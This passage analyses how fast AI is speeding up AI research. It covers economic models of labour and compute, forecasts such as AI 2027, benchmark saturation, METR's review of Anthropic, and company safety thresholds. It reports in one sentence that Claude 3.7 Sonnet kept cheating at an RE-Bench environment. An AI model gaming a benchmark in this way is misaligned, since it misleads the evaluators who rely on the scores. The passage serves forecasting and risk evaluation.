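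The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu got 0.89 when they calculated them differently, which implies complements rather than substitutes. They also note that adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result if the unadjusted version were correct, but it changed it completely. This is evidence against the unadjusted version, but it doesn't show that the adjusted one is correct.

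A comment on Davidson's essay uses historical growth rates to argue that compute and research labour are not strong complements. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become the scarce input long ago, and adding researchers would now speed up research enormously, which hardly anyone believes. However, the argument fails if experiments have to grow along with the models to be useful, because the number a laboratory can run may then not have grown at all.

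### From doubled progress back to researchers

Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers are now about ten times as productive depends on several of these assumptions. Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimated doubling of capabilities progress.

The first step is to convert a speed-up in capabilities into a speed-up in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose better algorithms and larger training runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic efficiency must improve three times as fast. If training compute had contributed only a third of the progress, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

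The next step, from algorithmic efficiency to labour, uses a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, which squares this range to 4 to 9 times the labour. Kwa's figure is lower, at 3.5 times, mostly because Kwa asks only what would double the speed of research. Cotra asks what would double the progress of models, which is harder because models also depend on training compute.

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the starting case, capabilities progress doubles, training compute contributed half of that progress before the doubling, and labour and experiment compute have equal weights in a Cobb–Douglas function.

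| Assumption | Speed-up in algorithmic efficiency | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 9 |
| Training compute contributed a third of progress | 2.5 | 6 |
| Training compute contributed two thirds | 4 | 16 |
| AI sped up progress by 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| AI sped up progress by 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| AI sped up progress by 3 | 5 | 25 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3 | 7 |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 3 | 27 |
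| σ is 0.83 | 3 | 12 |
| σ is 0.5 | 3 | Impossible |

The 1.7 comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which starts from METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Varying the speed-up across that range alone changes the answer from 2.6 to 25, so better economics would do little to narrow Cotra's estimate without a better measurement of the speed-up.

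The last row also implies that if AI has doubled capabilities progress while experiment compute has grown no faster than usual, labour and compute can't be as strongly complementary as a σ of 0.5 would make them. This conclusion depends on the size of the speed-up. If the true speed-up were 1.3 times, four times the labour would be enough to produce it even with that σ.

Only part of a gain in researcher productivity carries through to capabilities progress. In the starting case, making researchers four times as productive doubles the rate of algorithmic improvement and speeds up capabilities progress by 50%. Making them twice as productive speeds up capabilities progress by only about 20%.

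### Ideas that get harder to find

Cotra raises the estimate from 4–9 to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A laboratory normally compensates for harder problems by hiring people and buying processors. When AI speeds up progress, the difficulty of the problems increases faster than the number of staff and processors, so the labour speed-up has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

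How much labour has to rise depends on how long the acceleration has lasted. Cunningham and colleagues assume, for a rough calculation, that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. On that assumption, each further gain becomes three times as hard when efficiency triples, because keeping the same pace takes three times the effort. If efficiency starts improving twice as fast, it triples in six months instead of growing by a factor of 1.7, so the next gain is 1.7 times as hard as it would have been. The laboratory then needs 3.5 times the usual research effort to keep up the doubled pace. With equal weights, that takes 12 times the labour, up from 4 times at the start.

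If efficiency improves three times as fast, the labour needed goes from 9 times to 81 times in the same six months. An 81-fold labour speed-up is hard to believe, so if the acceleration was that strong and lasted that long, ideas probably get harder to find more slowly than this calculation assumes, or the laboratory got more out of its processors. Cotra's figure of 10 is reasonable for an acceleration that is modest or a few months old, but low for one that is strong and has lasted longer.

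### Picking the low apples

Cotra's calculation treats AI as something that multiplies researchers' labour. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a different effect, of agents that find improvements on their own. The possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly, while an agent quickly picks the low ones and can't reach the rest. If λ is the share within the agent's reach, the share of apples still on the tree is

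λ*e*^(−*x*−*y*) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*x*),

where *x* measures how much searching people have done and *y* how much agents have done. Agents appear only in the first term. Once they have cleared the low branches, running them for longer achieves nothing.

Suppose people find 10% of the remaining improvements each month, and a new agent can find 30% of them within days. The agent saves about 3.4 months of human work, but people then go back to finding 10% of what remains each month. An agent that could find 40% would save another month and a half. Each agent gives research a one-time gain, so research stays faster only if new agents keep arriving that can find improvements earlier ones could not. If AI multiplied labour instead, the faster pace would last longer without a new agent.

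An agent's gains on a benchmark depend on the starting code. RE-Bench's starting code is deliberately weak, so it leaves many easy improvements to find. A laboratory whose agents have worked on its training code for months has already made most of the improvements that a similar agent could find. In Cunningham and Shetty's words, "two agents are not as good as two humans", though one agent may be as good as one human. A high score on fresh code could therefore greatly overstate what the same agent would add to code that its predecessor has already improved.

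Their main evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By spring 2026, people and agents had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Only four recent improvements were listed as having help from AI systems, and two of those cut the training time by about 1% each. Muon, a training method that people devised in the same contest, cut it by 21%. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR later measured agents' returns on this problem and found that they levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

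The contest has unusually few easy improvements left, and stronger models have appeared since. Cunningham and Shetty also point out that their model omits the help agents give to people and the new easy improvements that appear when somebody makes a deep discovery. If improvements are close enough in difficulty, those found by each agent could even make the next one capable enough to continue the process without people. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic and found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A laboratory can keep accelerating while the returns to running one agent on one problem fall sharply, provided it keeps getting better agents and new problems.

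### Improvements that only appear at scale

An algorithm can also improve efficiency much more on a large training run than on a small one. Earlier research estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

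Most of the improvements produced less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but when the researchers tested the improvements together, the gain was only 7.9 times. A laboratory that adds up the gains from its agents' separate discoveries could overestimate its total gain in the same way.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text word by word, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about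 8-fold in their easiest comparison, 29-fold in a harder one, and an estimated 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute.

If this pattern continues, some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress depends on training runs getting larger. Faster researchers would then contribute less than Cotra assumes in the first step. In the table above, the labour speed-up needed rises from 9 to 16 if training compute contributes two thirds instead of half. Researchers limited to small experiments could also discard the best ideas, since an algorithm that looks mediocre or even harmful at small scale might still be the right choice for a large model.

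However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way from their experiments to the amounts of computing used in 2023. The largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They warn that tuning the LSTMs better could shrink the gap. They also didn't test reinforcement learning, which has since become a large part of training.

DeepSeek's V3 model is a more recent example of this pattern. It took about 2.8 million processor-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed supply of compute,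 they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones.

### Getting more out of the same processors

The two-input calculations hold experiment compute fixed, but extra labour can help a laboratory learn more from it. Davidson's suggestions include designing experiments better, stopping unpromising ones early and running smaller ones. Agents that catch a bug before a training run starts also save all the compute the faulty run would have used.

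These savings matter most when compute is the tightest constraint. If better work lets a laboratory run twice as many useful experiments on the same processors, ten times the labour gives 4.5 times the research effort under Cobb–Douglas, instead of 3.2. With a σ of 0.5, it gives 3.3 times the effort instead of 1.8, and the ceiling doubles from 2 to 4. Some of the savings can happen only once, since a laboratory that no longer wastes runs on bugs can't save more by fixing bugs.

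More efficient algorithms could let a laboratory run a growing number of experiments on the same processors. When a laboratory halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Davidson concludes that the real input to research is the number of experiments, which rises with software progress even when the number of processors doesn't. Partly for this reason, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that fully automated research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

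Whitfill and Wu's second version implies that this saving doesn't help. A better algorithm improves the largest model as much as it improves the experiments, so a laboratory that tests ideas at a hundredth of the scale of its largest run can still run only the same number of tests. Davidson replies that the number of such near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply, because larger training runs may have produced much of the measured progress.

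The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how well researchers can predict the results of a large run from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, someone who can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. People already have some of this skill, and a constant level of it wouldn't change the estimate of σ. But if agents keep getting better at it, the same processors will support a growing number of useful experiments. One RE-Bench environment tests a simple form of this skill. Progress there would be better evidence of a faster laboratory than the same progress on writing code, because faster coding only shortens the part of the ten-day test that AI has already made short.

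## Turning scores into speed-up estimates

To turn a benchmark score into a speed-up figure, a forecaster has to estimate how much of an agent's work is usable, how much time it saves, and how much of that saving remains after waiting for processors. Several groups have tried to do this. The score usually affects the result less than it seems to, because most of the result comes from these other estimates.

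### AI 2027: from RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

In April 2025 a group of forecasters released AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the supporting research, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could run 30 such agents for every human research engineer with 5% of its computing power, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents would have to write the code for experiments, but would not have to choose which ones to run.

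One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods, "benchmarks and gaps", started from RE-Bench, and the other extended METR's time-horizon trend. They dropped two of RE-Bench's seven environments, one because an agent with many attempts could do well by luck and one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating at it. On the other five, the best agent scored about 0.6, and the median person scored 0.66 after eight hours. They counted a score of 1.5 as saturation, which they thought was about what the best human could average. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

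They then added time for everything a superhuman coder needs that RE-Bench doesn't test, measured in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. These are the medians:

| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or scores | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
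| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The forecasters disagreed most about work without tests or scores, where FutureSearch's estimate is six times Jurkovic's. FutureSearch pointed out that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while people checked 3.4 times. Jurkovic found that, on METR's tasks of over an hour, models' best success rate on the messier tasks matched what they had achieved on the tidier ones seven months earlier. Both findings are relevant, but neither shows how much a laboratory would gain from an agent that closed the gap.

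The speed-ups came from separate guesses. Jurkovic guessed that algorithmic progress would be 5% to 60% faster at RE-Bench saturation than in 2024. In one plausible case, researchers would become 50% more productive, but algorithmic progress would be only 15% faster because compute is limited. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of all AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress in that case would be 7.5% faster. For the superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median estimate was 5.5 times faster algorithmic progress (80% interval 2 to 20), and Lifland's was 8.5 times (2.5 to 40).

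RE-Bench only helped to set the date when the first of these multipliers would apply, and no score was used to estimate the multipliers themselves. If the best agent of early 2025 had scored 0.3 instead of 0.6, the method would have predicted the same speed-up at saturation, but at a later date.

Between saturation and the superhuman coder, the multiplier was supposed to follow

*m* = 1 + (*m*₀ − 1) × [(*m*₁ − 1)/(*m*₀ − 1)]^*f*

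where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the multipliers at the start and end, and *f* is the share of the gaps that AI has closed. If *m*₀ is 1.1 and *m*₁ is 8.5, the multiplier halfway is 1.87. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed that their code had left out the subtraction of 1, which gave 3.06 instead. The error had changed Lifland and Jurkovic's median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months.

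Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, moving the median of this method from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, accounted for eight months of the shift. The listed changes were to the assumptions that connect scores to progress, and none came from a new RE-Bench score.

### How much a passed test should change a forecast

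In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked forecasters how particular test results would change their minds. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting contests.

METR asked for the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

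| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups agreed that they would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench. Many already expected such scores by 2027, and an expected result can't change a forecast much. Learning that an event has happened can multiply a probability by at most 1 divided by the probability the forecaster had given that event. Someone who was 90% sure that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, and gave the acceleration a 20% chance, could raise that estimate to at most 22% on hearing the result, even if acceleration were impossible without it. In that case, a failure would have lowered the estimate to zero.

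Some participants were less sure. One put the chance of a score of 1.4 at 50% or more. At 50%, a success could have doubled their forecast, but they also expected some training to the test, which can raise scores without giving models broader skills. Another thought that speeding up AI research a lot would take novelty and open-ended planning, which RE-Bench doesn't seem to capture. Both doubts are about whether the benchmark predicts real speed-ups, and they would apply however surprising the score was.

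METR sees the results as partial support for the idea that success on longer tasks better predicts automated research. The superforecasters' answers support this idea, but the experts' median hardly moved. The experts may have already expected AI to succeed at month-long projects, or they may have thought success wouldn't matter much, and the medians don't show which. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

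Experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were much more doubtful. This hypothetical agreement was the survey's most informative result, more so than any benchmark score. Such a panel would be judging the outcome that benchmarks are supposed to predict.

### How much research effort an ECI point must add

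In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues instead asked how much a better model would have to help researchers for AI progress to become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the numbers of researchers and processors stopped growing. AI could double a laboratory's rate of progress and still not meet this condition, if the faster pace would fade once the laboratory stopped hiring and buying chips.

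Cunningham and colleagues build their model from elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The most important here is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability. They define capability as *e*^ECI because only differences in the ECI are meaningful. The elasticity is then roughly the proportional increase in research effort from each extra ECI point.

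Suppose a laboratory makes its algorithms 1% more efficient. This improves its next model about as much as 1% more training compute would. A tenfold increase in compute has gone with a rise of about 15 ECI points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm, so a 1% increase corresponds to 0.065 points. The next improvement is then harder to find. Since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, finding it at the same pace should take about 1% more effort. For the better model to supply that effort and maintain the pace of progress without new researchers or processors, each ECI point has to add 1%/0.065, or about 15%, to research effort. If each point adds more, progress accelerates.

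The general condition is

(*g*_A / *g*_R) × ε × 6.5 > 1

where *g*_A and *g*_R are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, and ε is the research effort gained per ECI point. When the two growth rates are equal, ε has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching between them had made its research 15% more productive.

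Nobody has measured that gain, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is well below the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is too high.

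The 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The 9% also combines figures for two different models, because the fourfold gain comes from a staff survey about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

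### Engineer uplift and research effort

Staff productivity is only one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, roughly its share of spending, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, or 3% per ECI point. With a weight of one half, the gain is about 4% per point.

Staff surveys could also underestimate the gain, because staff may not count agents' unsupervised work as part of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another estimate, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running agents by γ, a measure of how much an extra ECI point is worth compared with running more agents. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running agents to cross the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.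 No company has published how much of its research budget goes on running agents.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The figure of a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times for the whole development process. Putting these into their formula gives quite different thresholds (the sixfold growth in the last row is an illustration, to allow for the rapid growth in agents):

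| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 10 times | 6 times | 12% |

The ECI tests finished models, so an estimate for the whole process seems a better match than one for pretraining. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold is 7%, which the 9% gain exceeds but the gains of 3% or 4% don't. It is therefore plausible that progress wasn't yet self-sustaining, but only if the fourfold figure is too high or labour is a fairly small part of research effort.

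### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones matter for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If agents got much better at shortening training runs, AI research would accelerate even if they remained poor at tasks such as negotiating a contract.

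This is a point in favour of research benchmarks. RE-Bench is a poor test of general usefulness, but it may cover the narrow skills that matter most, which the ECI obscures by averaging them with other skills.

Time horizons can vary greatly between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% time horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's suite. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, had expected them to be about four times longer. A forecaster who converts time horizons into speed-ups therefore also needs to know how much of a laboratory's work is easy to check.

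Narrow progress can also run out. If a kernel already uses half of a processor's theoretical capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Gains shrink too if agents can improve only some of the processes that training depends on. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary gains growth spurts. Scores and research speed would rise together during a growth spurt, and a formula fitted to that period would overestimate later progress.

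### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies also convert scores into judgements about research speed when they decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. They don't need an exact speed-up for this, because they can choose tasks that any model capable of dangerously accelerating research should be able to do. If a new model tries these tasks and fails, the company can rule out the danger, but it learns much less if the model passes.

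Anthropic used task suites in this way until its models began to pass them. Tom's Hardware reports that, on Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and Mythos Preview reached 52 times eleven months later. Mythos Preview would have passed any limit set between those figures, so the test would have stopped ruling anything out within a year.

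As the suites saturated, Anthropic relied more on other evidence. Its February 2026 risk report combined the suites' results with monitoring for acceleration and the survey of 16 staff. METR concluded that this evidence didn't adequately support the report's claim of very low risk.

Anthropic's monitoring compares how fast scores rose before and after a break in the trend. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the company combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fits one straight line to the scores before the break and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 14 points a year before the break and 21 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.5.

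This calculation depends little on any single score. The slope ratio can only detect an acceleration that has already produced better models, whereas a task suite is meant to give warning before research speeds up. The ratio also can't identify what caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, well before agents did much of the laboratories' work. Around that time, reasoning models appeared and laboratories began to put more into reinforcement learning.

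Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets two conditions for what it calls dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes them, capabilities must be improving, or be expected by Anthropic to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than, for example, faster growth in compute. The company effectively replaced a test of what a model can do with a measurement of how fast capabilities improve.

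This threshold is more relevant but harder to apply. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete task tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

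None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's later assessment of Anthropic as evidence that the company has now crossed it. Anthropic has written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

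### How the forecasts compare with later measurements

The score predictions in AI 2027's method were fairly accurate. Lifland and Jurkovic's curve reached RE-Bench saturation in 2026, and wunan noted that by late 2025 Anthropic was describing all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. Nearly saturating those tests isn't quite the same as scoring 1.5 on RE-Bench, but the timing was about right.

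The conversion from scores to speed is harder to grade. Lifland's medians, a starting multiplier of 1.15 and the corrected formula imply that the overall pace of progress doubles when AI is about two thirds of the way from saturation to a superhuman coder. That point comes 21 months after saturation, so saturation in late 2025 would put the doubling in the second half of 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were already improving twice as fast over the year to October 2026, but it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3. The formula reaches 1.3 after 13 months, around the end of 2026. The forecast was therefore about a year too slow if the true figure is 2, and nearly on time if it is 1.3.

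Opinion about the scenario as a whole has changed just as much. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced it, estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group thought uplift in late 2025 had only reached the level it had originally assumed for early 2025. In November, after METR's assessment, Mowshowitz wrote that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Part of this reversal arises because the group's judgement on uplift concerned how much AI helps researchers, while Mowshowitz's relied on how fast models were improving.

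According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This fits Redwood Research's April estimate of a labour speed-up of about 1.55 at Anthropic, which becomes a research speed-up of about 1.27 with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour. METR's central estimate of 2 is far higher, though the bottom of its range meets the top of Greenblatt's. If METR's central estimate is right, Greenblatt probably underestimated how much AI was helping researchers, because changing the weight for labour couldn't raise a labour speed-up of 1.55 to a research speed-up of 2.

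Forecasts based on time horizons may also have been too cautious. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, linked a doubling of research speed inside laboratories to horizons of six months (about 1,000 working hours), which it forecast for early 2028. When METR made its estimate for Anthropic, its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated benchmark scores. In a survey that Epoch AI later reviewed, the median forecaster expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 88% during 2025. It reached 81%, little more than half the expected gain. METR's central estimate implies that it would have been a mistake to respond to this shortfall by lowering forecasts of how much AI research would speed up in 2026, and that they should have been raised instead.

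## Acceleration measured inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, based on an unusually close look at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

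Most of the team concluded that on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention the type of task.

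### How METR estimated the change in pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Anthropic, METR compares how fast scores rose before and after a break in the trend. A simple formula for such a bent line is

score = *a* + *b* · *t* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

where *t* is time and *t*₀ is the date of the bend. Scores rise by *b* points a year before that date and by *b* + *c* points a year after it, so the acceleration is (*b* + *c*)/*b*. With the bend in October 2025, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times. Scores have since risen by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before.

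A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because *c* can be zero, so a better fit alone is weak evidence of acceleration. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI instead fitted several kinds of curve to part of the record and compared how well each predicted the rest. In April it reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, which it attributed to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

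A single exceptional model can also look like a bend in the trend. By Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models, while Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above it. Perhaps Anthropic made one big advance and otherwise continued at the old pace. The table compares this possibility with two others, using illustrative figures of 15 points a year for the old trend and, where there is a jump, 6 points for its size, six months after the break.

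| Time since the break | Jump, then the old slope | Jump, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | No jump, slope of 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 points | 4 points | 7 points |
| 6 months | 13.5 points | 13.5 points | 14.5 points |
| 12 months | 21 points | 26 points | 29 points |
| 24 months | 36 points | 50 points | 58 points |

Six months after the break, the three differ by only one point, which is too little to measure. After twelve months, a jump alone is 8 points below the steeper slope. The most recent models are therefore the most informative. Many of Anthropic's were unreleased, and METR received their scores but neither requested nor received access to try the models itself. Brinsa reports that METR dated each model by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

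Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models settle the matter because they rule out a jump at Mythos with no other change, which the public models alone could not do. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9.

A mixture of a jump and a steeper slope is hard to rule out, because in the table it is only 3 points behind the steeper slope alone after a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches it quite well. In another version, the slope becomes 1.69 times as steep, starting ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and train the next one with its help. dprkay guesses that the pace has only recently doubled and was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

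METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how METR assumes difficulty is distributed across tasks. Other assumptions give values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

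The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including those models would distort the comparison. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration by lowering the pace METR uses as its baseline.

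### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure.

Taken literally, the 80% makes AI's contribution smaller than the headline figure. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2, so the progress speed-up is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If AI caused only half of the increase, the speed-up would be 1.3. With METR's 80%, a total acceleration of 1.3 gives a progress speed-up of 1.2, and a total acceleration of 3 gives 2.1.

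METR, which Anthropic had shown how much compute went into each kind of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before the break, so it could have steepened the line only by growing faster. A tenfold increase in compute has been associated with a gain of about 15 points on Epoch AI's index. If AECI points are worth about the same, an extra 14 points a year would have required compute's yearly growth factor to rise roughly eightfold or more, for example from 4 to 34. METR would easily have noticed such a large change.

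Compute growth could have caused a jump even if it didn't cause a steeper slope. dprkay finds it hard not to assume a jump at Mythos, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. A company can also make its models improve faster by using the same compute differently, for instance by doing more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

Hiring may also have contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay counts two of the 11 quoted researchers as mentioning it. Brinsa also reports another researcher's account that coding up an idea could take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI's help staff now test many more ideas. The staff's informal reports of a twelvefold uplift came from emoji votes in Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

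METR concedes that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Its 80% figure refers to October 2026, so it requires AI to have taken over from those factors as they faded, while the slope stayed steep. That could have happened, but the public scores can't show it, because two causes in succession would produce the same straight line as one.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) offers the most specific rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Epoch AI puts the new rate at 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning training. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, almost all of the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up only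 in late 2025, by a similar factor, and ordinary public scores are enough to show it. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier acceleration, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

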